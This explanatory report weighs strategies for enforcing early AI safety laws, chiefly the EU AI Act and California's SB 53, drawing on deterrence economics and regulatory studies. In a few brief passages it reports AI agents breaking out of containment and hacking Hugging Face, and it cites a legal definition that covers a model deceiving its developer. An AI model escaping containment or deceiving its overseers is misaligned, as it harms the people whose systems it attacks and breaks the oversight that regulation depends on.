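# Choosing an enforcement strategy for the first AI safety rules

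## What are the first AI safety rules, and what are the options for enforcing them?

AI safety rules for developers are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to study and limit the dangers of those models, and to tell a public authority when something goes wrong. This work used to be voluntary in Europe and the United States. The first binding rules came from the European Union, whose AI Act placed duties on model developers from 2 August 2025, and from California, whose law SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. An authority in each place can now punish violations, but neither law settles which companies the authority should approach first, how hard it should press them, or what it should do when they fall short.

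### What developers must do

The AI Act covers subjects ranging from banned uses of AI to the labelling of deepfakes. Its rules for developers of advanced AI cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that much computation. Such a model is small by current standards, so the rules apply well beyond the few famous laboratories.

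The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the provision, requires every provider of such a model (the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based) to produce four things: technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, ready for the authorities on request; separate information for businesses that build on the model; a policy for respecting copyright; and a public summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

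"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for dangers that the most advanced models pose and that could spread widely, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold, though the Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ figure, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

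If that argument fails, or the developer never makes it, the heavier duties apply. Article 55 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) requires the developer to evaluate the model, which includes deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. It sets no pass mark and specifies no particular test. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard replaces it. A company that doesn't adopt the Code must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

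The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) instead requires each large developer to write its own safety rules, which the state can then enforce. The law applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning, but its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they do in response, how they use outside assessors, how they guard unreleased models against theft, and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. They must follow the framework, and if they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

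The statute sets no minimum for how strict a framework must be. A careful lawyer could presumably draft one that promises very little, and each promise a company adds increases its legal risk.

The other Californian duties concern disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

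Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The definition is narrow. It covers the theft of a model or loss of control over it, if either causes death or injury; harm from a realised catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the event did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

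### Who enforces the rules

The European Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities handle most of the rest of the AI Act. Developers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the powers to investigate and punish them began only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that they did not change when these powers began.

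*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's escalating enforcement powers. The office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, bring in independent experts, and insist on access to the source code. It can then require the company to comply, reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the market. Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover back all of these powers. Before an evaluation or an order, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make legally binding any promises the company makes in an Article 93 dialogue.

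California's law, SB 53, has no such ladder. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports but cannot penalise anyone. Only the attorney general can, by suing in civil court for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The attorney general can talk to a company before suing it, but SB 53 itself provides no milder or harsher penalty than the lawsuit, and no power to order a test or a repair.

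Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats most of California's duties for the same class of developers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the main differences are a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office that can write further rules, while the attorney general sues for penalties. Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

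### Three enforcement strategies

Exemplary prosecution means putting most of the enforcement effort into publicly prosecuting one or a few serious offenders, so that others take notice. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit may have other purposes, but other developers in the state will have read about it.

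In a sweep, the regulator checks or charges many firms over the same obligation at about the same time. The AI Office did something close to this on 24 August 2026, when it sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

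Cooperative escalation, which scholars also call responsive regulation, starts with advice and dialogue. The regulator moves on to warnings, orders, fines and bans only when the milder step fails. One example is the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a developer go through the developer's risk work. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

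The strategies differ on three choices that a regulator has to make at the outset.

| Strategy | How many firms it approaches | How severe the first step is | How public it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplary prosecution | One or a few | Severe: a lawsuit or a formal charge | Very public, since the audience is the point |
| Sweep | Many, or all | Anything from a questionnaire to a charge, but much the same for everyone | The campaign is usually public; each firm's answers may not be |
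| Cooperative escalation | Any number, each at its own pace | Mild: advice, questions, a meeting | Mostly private until a step fails |

A regulator can mix these approaches. The AI Office was holding private dialogues with developers before it sent its letters, and it has said that the dialogues will continue. A sweep can also begin an escalation if the regulator goes back to the firms whose answers were poor. Before the office's powers began, Christoph wrote that its first decision was whether to ask every signatory of the Code how it was meeting its commitments or wait for a specific failure. He preferred asking everyone, because that would expose gaps before they "harden into accepted practice".

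The labels still matter because staff time is limited. A lawyer who spends a year on a case against one company has less time to read other companies' risk assessments.

Publicity deserves more attention than it usually gets, because both legal systems keep a lot secret by default. The AI Office must treat the documents it obtains as confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. So when a regulator corrects one developer in private, the others learn nothing unless the regulator also publishes guidance. A lawsuit informs all of them at once, though they may learn more about litigation than about testing models.

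### Companies that will not comply and companies that cannot yet

Compliance capacity is a firm's ability to meet a rule: the staff, tests, records, incident detection and internal authority that compliance takes. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents shows what that involves. To meet it, a developer needs logs of what its models did, people or software reading the logs, a shared understanding of which events count, and someone senior enough to send the report even if it embarrasses the company. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A developer with no detection discovers nothing, and the 15 days never start. (The European duty is tighter on this point, since developers must "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them.)

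Some firms have what they need to comply, or could easily buy it, and still do not. They may think a proper evaluation would delay a launch, or that nobody will check. Others are willing to comply but cannot yet. Large developers rarely lack money, at least in California, where the main duties start at $500 million in revenue. They are more likely to lack people who know how to measure a danger that nobody has measured before, or a safety team with enough authority to hold back a product. Developers covered by the European rules vary more in their resources, because those thresholds depend on computation rather than revenue.

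Firms that are unwilling to comply and firms that are unable to comply can look identical from outside, since both produce a thin risk assessment, late. A fine gives an unwilling firm a reason to change its mind, but an incapable firm still has no safety test after paying it. The incapable firm may even end up worse off if it spends its next budget on cosmetic compliance, meaning policies and paperwork that would satisfy a court but do not change what the firm does. Patience gives an incapable firm time to hire and build, but it also gives an unwilling firm a year without penalty.

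The Commission had to draw this line in the first year of the Act, and it used the Code of Practice to do so. If a company had signed the Code but not yet implemented all of it, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up. That allowance ended on 2 August 2026. Companies that haven't signed, of which Christoph names Meta as the most prominent, can expect more information requests and more detailed ones. A signature is a crude measure of willingness, because signing is easy and a company may stay out for legal reasons while testing its models well. Its advantage is that an official can check it without knowing how to test a model.

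That attraction is strong at the moment. Article 55 requires evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", and the field changes so quickly that a developer and an official can disagree in good faith about what the state of the art is. Few people can settle the argument. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of independent evaluators qualified to assess them as even smaller. In New York, Governor Hochul announced the new oversight office's first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

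California is still establishing the auditing profession that would check compliance. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two statutes from September 2026. One sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations, and the other requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, three years after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI supported both statutes. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that national and international standards were still developing.

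For the next few years, regulators will often have to choose a response without being sure which kind of firm they are dealing with. The choice also affects how quickly firms improve, because developers, auditors and regulators all recruit from the same small group of specialists. A developer that receives a lawsuit or a long questionnaire will probably assign some of its safety staff to the reply. Those staff may learn what to build if the questions are about which tests the firm should be running, but answering questions about who approved which document takes weeks away from testing and improves only the firm's records.

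## When does the threat of a penalty make an AI developer comply?

Economists usually begin with Gary Becker's model in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. In this model, people break the law when they expect to gain more from the offence than from using the same time and money elsewhere. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

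For a firm, the decision depends on three quantities. C is the cost of complying, which the firm saves by breaking the rule. F is the penalty. The probability of punishment, p, combines the chance that the authority discovers the violation with the chance that it then goes on to punish it. The expected penalty is p × F, so a firm that only calculates, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, complies when

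C < p × F

Doubling the probability of a penalty (p) has the same effect on a risk-neutral firm as doubling the fine (F), but it costs the public more. Catching more violators takes inspectors and lawyers, while raising the fine in a statute is almost free. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. People with experience of the courts tend to believe that certainty of punishment deters better than severity, but in Becker's model that holds only for offenders who enjoy risk.

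Legislators rarely follow the argument to its end, because they cap fines. The European and Californian caps are very far apart.

### What the maximum fines can deter

Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping a duty, such as an evaluation that its own safety framework promises. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Even if the attorney general is certain to sue and win the full amount, the developer still gains $4 million. To make skipping the duty a losing choice, the attorney general would have to prove more than five violations at the full rate, or more than ten if the developer thinks it has an even chance of escaping a penalty. The section has no rule for counting violations, so one skipped evaluation might amount to one violation or several. A single maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's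 revenue for the companies that carry the law's main duties, which all have revenue above $500 million.

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the fining provision, caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an assumed turnover of $20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to $600 million. If compliance costs $5 million, it is cheaper than breaking the rules whenever the chance of receiving the maximum fine is above about 0.8 percent (5/600, or one in 120). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover at more than €9 billion.

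The answer changes a lot with the size of the saving and of the actual fine:

| Penalty | Chance of punishment needed if the firm saves $5 million | If it saves $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation at the maximum ($1 million) | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| AI Act maximum on $20 billion turnover ($600 million) | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| A tenth of that maximum ($60 million) | 8.3% | 83% |

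The one-tenth fine is only an illustration, but a developer would be naive to assume it would be fined the maximum. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) describes Norway's pollution authority, which could close plants, confiscate profits and seek fines or prison terms, but hardly ever did. Most cases never reached a court. The Commission's record is short but similar. Christoph notes that its early cases against large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, produced no fines in their first year.

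Article 101 gives several reasons to expect a fine of less than 3 percent. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, respect proportionality, and take account of the company's commitments, including those under the Code of Practice. The company can respond to preliminary findings before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The official text applies the full 3 percent ceiling to ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1 percent for both.

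The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to any developer with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €100 million in turnover could in theory be fined 15 percent of it. But if that developer could save €5 million by not complying, the chance of a maximum fine would have to exceed one in three to deter it.

Whether fines deter violations also depends on how many firms are breaking the rules at once. In Nyborg and Telle's model, an authority has a fixed budget for prosecutions, and spending too little on a case leads to a weaker penalty. When few firms violate, the authority can afford to pursue each one fully, so the threat is credible and firms comply. When most firms violate, the budget is spread so thinly that the penalty falls below the cost of complying, and firms have no reason to stop. Widespread compliance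 and widespread violation can therefore each sustain themselves. In the paper's example, there are 1,000 firms, compliance costs each one $20,000, and every dollar spent on prosecution produces $2 of penalty. A penalty that matches the cost of compliance therefore takes about $10,000 to prosecute. The authority needs roughly that much in reserve while everyone complies, but roughly $10 million to restore compliance once everyone has stopped. This result comes from a model that assumes the authority already sees every violation, but it gives a new regulator a reason to care about compliance in the first year.

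The European Commission can restrict access to a model as well as fine its developer, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the same $20 billion developer earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, and half of that from its newest model, each month without that model on the European market would put about $208 million of revenue at risk. Over three months, the total would exceed the maximum fine. This overstates the loss somewhat, because some customers would use an older model instead and revenue is not profit. Still, the power to restrict access may be a bigger threat to a large developer than a fine, if the developer believes the Commission would use it.

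### Why firms comply when penalties are small

Firms have complied with environmental law more than the condition C < p × F predicts, as the economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, break the puzzle into three facts about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): the agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, the expected penalty for a violator it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying, and firms nevertheless complied a significant part of the time.

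The last of these facts is less certain than the others. Nyborg and Telle report only that observers believed most firms were complying, and an agency that seldom inspects cannot be sure. A study discussed below reports that in 1998 and 1999 the EPA found "significant non-compliance" with clean-water rules at 43 percent of 244 American pulp mills, with clean-air rules at 21 percent, and with solid-waste rules at none. Most other dirty industries did worse. So firms comply more than the penalties alone would predict, but far from fully.

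Penalties can still reduce violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimate that one additional fine for water pollution cut the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because firms other than the one fined committed fewer violations.

Some economists have tried to explain the puzzle while still assuming that firms weigh the expected penalty against the cost of complying. Harrington proposed that the agency treats firms with a bad record more harshly, but Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, found that people in a laboratory responded to such a scheme less sharply than his model predicts. Heyes and Rickman suggest that the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Other researchers have asked firms directly.

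**Reputation.** *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) examined 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All used the same production technology, so they faced roughly the same technical problems. The study draws on about 70 interviews, mainly with environmental and mill managers but also with regulators, activists and others, and on pollution data for most of the mills. On average, the mills released 37 percent of the water pollutants their permits allowed.

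The managers' usual explanation was "social licence", meaning acceptance by the local community and the wider public. Managers at one mill said they most feared informal sanctions from neighbours and the media. Another mill spent $13 million on odour control that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50.

The most persuasive evidence is a comparison of two mills in the same US state, under the same laws and the same agencies. One stood on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and several environmental groups, and had an exemplary record. The other was the main employer in a remote company town and had a worse record, although it belonged to a larger corporation whose profits were above average for the companies in the study. Two mills are a small sample, and managers have an obvious interest in describing themselves as good neighbours. The study also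 could not measure social pressure numerically. But differences in the law cannot explain the gap between the mills, and lack of money is an unlikely explanation.

The same study documents the limits of reputation. It works best on harms that people can smell or see, or that reach them in a product. Activists could mobilise consumers against dioxin, a toxic by-product of chlorine bleaching, partly because it turned up in nappies and coffee filters. Reputation also does little to justify very expensive measures. The paper company Champion spent $1 billion on environmental improvements, $330 million of it at a single mill in North Carolina. Pulp prices then fell, and Champion sold the mill, which by then had much higher capital costs than its competitors. Investors would generally support such spending only if regulation forced competitors to spend as much. The same researchers reported in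 *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) that social pressure fell short in road haulage, presumably because few people know or care which company owns a passing truck.

**Fear of stricter rules.** Public anger can also lead to legislation. After dioxin was found in shellfish near pulp mills in British Columbia in 1988, the province tightened its pollution limits and raised fines within a year. In 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate chlorinated discharges by the end of 2002. The highest discharge among its mills fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp in 1991 to about 0.7 in 1998. A firm that expects stricter rules may comply with a weak rule to avoid a strong one. It may also do more than the weak rule requires, so that it has less to rebuild later. In *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham credit stricter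 regulation itself, along with political pressure, with large improvements over 30 years, during which the mills also became more alike.

**Duty.** Some people obey the law because they think they should. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, compared calculation, a sense of duty, and the wish for other people's approval as motives for Danish farmers to follow environmental rules. Duty and approval together influenced compliance as much as calculation did. May (2004), in *Compliance Motivations*, found that a sense of obligation was also important for American homebuilders following building codes.

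Enforcement can damage this motive. Winter and May found that formal, rule-bound inspection helped up to a point, while coercion by inspectors could backfire. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of the same trade-off between the likelihood and the size of penalties, cites evidence that financial incentives can crowd out willingness to comply, particularly when they are small. SB 53's penalty is small for the companies concerned, and their managers may come to treat $1 million as the price of skipping a duty and stop thinking of the duty as an obligation.

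It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI companies. A farmer who feels bound by a rule can follow it, but in a large developer the person who feels bound may be a safety researcher, while someone else decides the launch date.

**Ignorance of the rule** explains some of the remaining violations. Awareness of the rules was critical to the Danish farmers' compliance, and Winter and May (2015) later found in *Street-level Bureaucrats and Regulatory Deterrence* that it also affected how far inspectors could deter violations. A firm that doesn't know it has a duty never compares C with p × F, so a larger fine changes nothing until someone explains the duty. OpenAI and Google will know that the AI Act exists, but a small company that has modified someone else's model may well not know that it has become a provider. Even a large company can be unsure what counts as an adequate evaluation.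 In such cases, an hour of guidance could improve compliance more than a larger fine would.

### How AI developers differ from factories and banks

There are few developers, so an authority can look at every one of them each year, which raises p. The AI Office sent its August 2026 requests to a little over 30 companies, whereas the EPA had 244 pulp mills to compare in just one of dozens of industries. The advantage disappears if several developers fall short at the same time, because even five or six contested cases might take up all of a small office's time.

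The largest developers are also rich. Their wealth raises F under the AI Act but not under SB 53. The AI Act bases F on the previous year's turnover, so a developer that has since doubled its revenue faces a fine of at most 1.5 percent of its current turnover. Rich developers can also hire lawyers to contest a case for years, which can lower the chance that discovery leads to punishment. The direct cost of compliance, such as staff and computing time, is small relative to their budgets.

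The close attention of journalists, researchers and politicians raises both p and the reputational part of F. This attention is much better at catching problems in products than problems inside a company. Anyone can notice a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but a skipped test is hard for outsiders to notice. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU found out from a company blog post. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained about this, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business press. If discovery depends on what companies choose to disclose, a heavy fine can make them disclose less or look less hard for problems, so a higher F may lower p.

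The Commission has since opened other routes. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on the models. 高 adds that any individual or company may file a complaint, and that the whistleblower tool is confidential. The whistleblower tool probably raises p the most, because employees are often the only people who know that a test did not take place.

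Competition between developers raises C, probably by more than anything else on this list. The $5 million in the example above covered only the work itself. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, or about $19 million a week, and a proper evaluation delays it by two weeks. The cost of complying rises to about $43 million, and the chance of a maximum European fine has to exceed 7 percent, up from 0.8 percent, before the evaluation pays. The true cost could be lower if customers wait, or higher if they sign long contracts with a rival. The delay is also much cheaper when every competitor accepts the same one, just as the pulp mills could justify expensive equipment more easily when the law bound their competitors too.

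The worst harms are rare, which lowers p for any authority that waits for damage before it acts. A pulp mill that cuts corners discharges more waste the same week, but a developer that skips a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons will, in most years, see nothing happen, and its managers may conclude that the test was unnecessary. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth, and no fine can take more than the company has. An authority can act sooner by punishing the failure to test. Similarly, Nyborg and Telle report that Norwegian pollution inspectors put substantial emphasis on whether firms had followed required procedures, partly because breaches of emission limits were very difficult to verify. However, compliance with procedures is also the easiest kind to fake on paper.

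Finally, developers replace their models within months. This lowers the effective F, since a fine that arrives two years later matters less in a launch decision, and an order to withdraw a model costs little once customers have moved to its successor. Frequent releases also raise C, because each model needs its own evaluation and paperwork. But a company that has already built a test, hired people to run it and made time for it in the release schedule can test its next model for much less, at least until its models become too capable for the test. Frequent releases also let the authority check every few months, when the developer has the most to lose from a delay.

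## Does prosecuting the worst offender change how the others behave?

In Nyborg and Telle's example, restoring compliance after every firm has stopped complying costs about a thousand times as much as maintaining it. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, and Beau Kilmer worked out a cheaper way to restore it. Kleiman (2009) explains the method in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, using a small game between rational offenders. An authority that can punish only one violator at a time can still bring a whole group into compliance, provided it announces beforehand whom it will punish first.

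### How one threat could discipline ten developers

Suppose ten developers each gain 30 by skipping a required evaluation. The penalty is 100, and the regulator has the staff for one case a year. If it picks its target at random from among the violators, each violator's expected loss depends on how many others there are:

| Developers violating | Expected loss for each | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|
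| 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 5 | 20 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | 33 | No |
| 1 | 100 | No |

As in Nyborg and Telle's model, once all the firms violate the rules or all comply, they stay that way. Kleiman compares the firms to a class of children who end up well behaved or unruly because of chance events at the start.

One way for the regulator to break the bad pattern is to add staff. If it could pursue four cases at once, the expected loss would rise to 40 even with all ten developers violating, and every developer would then comply. The regulator could return to a single case team the following year, since one team is enough to deter a lone violator. A temporary increase in capacity can therefore have a lasting effect, and a regulator with more capacity may end up punishing fewer firms. Acting early also helps. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade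 in Tobacco Products*, show that when the rewards of illegal trade are rising, enforcement achieves more before the market has grown than after.

The other solution needs no extra staff. The regulator publishes a list of the ten developers and promises to prosecute whichever violator is highest on it. The developer at the top now loses 100 if it violates, whatever the others do, so it complies. The second developer can predict this, so it knows that it would be the highest violator and complies too. The same reasoning applies to each developer down to the tenth, so the regulator never has to open a case.

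Real managers may not trust a chain of ten deductions. If they don't, a regulator can instead concentrate on one or two developers until they comply, then use the freed staff to take on the next. Kleiman calls this "dynamic concentration" and cites the HOPE probation programme and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina, as signs that it can work in practice.

Both programmes dealt with individuals whose violations officials could often see. Officials can read a drug test in minutes, but a regulator may never learn that a developer skipped an evaluation. In the example, the developer at the top of the list complies only if it thinks the chance of being caught and punished is above 30 percent. Otherwise it breaks the rule, and so does every developer after it on the list.

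This makes the first case risky. Suppose developers think the regulator has a 60 percent chance of punishing any violation it pursues. The expected loss for the developer at the top of the list is then 60, twice the gain of 30. If the regulator loses its first case and developers lower their estimate to 25 percent, the expected loss falls to 25, less than the gain, and the list stops deterring the top developer and then those below it. A slow victory causes a similar problem, because if the case takes three years, the other nine developers know that the regulator's only team will be busy throughout.

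### Why the worst offender may be the wrong place to start

The order of the list doesn't matter when every firm gains the same from violating, but it does when one firm gains much more than the others. Suppose one of the ten developers gains 120, perhaps because skipping the evaluation lets it launch before a rival. That developer will violate even if punishment is certain.

Suppose a regulator with one case team ranks ten firms for prosecution, and one of them would violate the rules even if it were sure to be prosecuted. If the regulator ranks that firm first, the case occupies the team, the other nine face no threat, and all ten violate. If the regulator ranks it last, the other nine comply in turn and only that firm violates. The worst offender is quite likely to be such a firm, since firms often become the worst because they gain the most from violating or are least able to comply.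 On this reasoning, a regulator should start with the firms that are easiest to deter.

That advice wrongly treats all violations as equally harmful. A regulator can hardly leave the developer most likely to cause a catastrophe until last just because that developer is stubborn. But the regulator should expect the case to be expensive and keep some staff free to deal with other developers.

Unlike a list of names, a promise to prosecute whoever is worst means that each developer will want to stay slightly ahead of the worst, if developers can observe each other. This could raise standards, but it could also do very little if one developer is far behind, because the rest are safe from prosecution as long as they stay ahead of it. Developers can also compare published safety frameworks much more easily than unpublished tests, so they may compete on the quality of their documents.

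Kleiman's threat works best when the regulator never has to carry it out, whereas exemplary prosecution punishes past conduct and leaves everyone else to guess what the regulator will do next. Whether they will expect to be prosecuted for similar conduct is an empirical question.

### Fines at American paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) provides the most encouraging evidence. It estimated that a state's water-pollution violations fell by two-thirds in the year after a fine. The estimate is based on monthly reports of two common pollutants from 217 large pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The 23 authorities regulating these mills imposed only 24 fines for those pollutants during that period, averaging $48,000.

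Shimshack and Ward separated a fine's effect on every mill in the state from any additional effect on the fined mill. The shared effect reduced the probability of a violation by 64 percent. The additional effect brought the fined mill's total reduction to only 67 percent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mills seem to have treated a neighbour's fine as information about the regulator. The shared effect fell to about 27 percent in the second year, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

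The authorities also issued 44 formal orders and notices without fines, and Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from them on anyone.

These are large effects from small fines, but there are some reasons for caution. Only eight of the 23 authorities fined anyone for these pollutants. Fines also tend to follow periods of poor compliance, so part of the improvement may be a return to normal, although the analysis controls for lasting differences between mills and for trends over time. Violations were already uncommon, with a little over 2 percent of mills in breach in an average month.

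The mills reported their own pollution, so they could have responded to a neighbour's fine by hiding violations. Shimshack and Ward looked for this and found no sign of it. Mills reported much the same results whether or not an inspector was present. Employees had a strong reason to report honestly, because the company paid the pollution fines but an employee who falsified a report could go to prison.

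AI developers can keep more secret than mills could. A mill had to measure the same two pollutants every month, while a developer largely decides which dangers to test for and how much to write down. If prosecutors in the first case use a company's internal test results to prove it knew about a danger, lawyers at other companies may advise against running such tests or keeping the results. California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company acted knowingly, carries some of this risk. A case about a missing test or a concealed incident would instead encourage testing and record-keeping, because the offence would be the failure to test or report.

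### What publicity adds

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. In 2009 OSHA told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications and described the violations in detail.

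OSHA kept the cutoff secret, so employers could not aim to stay just below it. An employer with $39,000 in penalties was otherwise much like one with $41,000, but the second was more likely to appear in the newspaper. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. Johnson (2017), an earlier draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, compared later compliance at workplaces near employers just above and just below the cutoff. It measured compliance only at inspections OSHA had planned independently of any accident or complaint.

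After a press release about one workplace's violations, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Earlier research had found that inspecting a workplace directly reduced its later violations by 28 to 48 percent, so publicity about a neighbour apparently reduced violations more than an inspection did. Violations also fell, by less, at workplaces up to 50 kilometres away, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, and serious injuries fell too.

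The study's best-known figure is that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. The 2017 draft gave the figure as "at least 40", and the larger number depends on how many workplaces the news can reach. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) reports that Johnson assumed about 311 inspections of other facilities in the same industry within 31 miles. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) says that workplaces within that distance improve 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. Three-quarters of 311 is about 233, so the published 210 presumably comes from a similar calculation that multiplies a moderate improvement by a large number of workplaces.

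Publicity led employers to improve only where unions were strong. Johnson found this both when comparing states whose laws weakened unions with other states and when comparing counties by how many workers belonged to a union. It made no difference whether the employer's own staff were union members. This is probably because workers can use a news story to argue for safer conditions, but need bargaining power to press the argument. Customers can respond to publicity too. A week after OSHA publicised violations at a flavouring manufacturer, Starbucks stopped buying from it. A former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

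Few AI developers have unions, but their researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. Large business customers also ask about safety before they sign contracts. It is unknown whether researchers and customers would react to a missed evaluation as workers react to a missing guardrail. Unlike a guardrail, which protects the worker who complains about it, an AI evaluation mostly protects people outside the company.

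Johnson's result is also weaker evidence for prosecuting the worst offender than it appears. The employers near the cutoff were in roughly the top 1 percent by penalty, but they weren't the most extreme cases in the country. OSHA had already finished the inspections and set the penalties, so the press release cost it almost nothing. A regulator that sues one company for years spends far more to get publicity. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 percent of workplaces a year, so a news story may have reminded many managers that the agency existed, whereas AI developers already know who regulates them.

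### What firms remember about other firms' penalties

The paper-mill and workplace studies measure changes in behaviour but not what managers knew. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) chose eight serious penalties that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000, then telephoned the people responsible for compliance at 233 firms in the same states and industries as the penalised firms to ask what they knew. In one of the eight cases, a Denver metal-plating company had discharged metals into the sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years, and a vice-president received a 12-month sentence.

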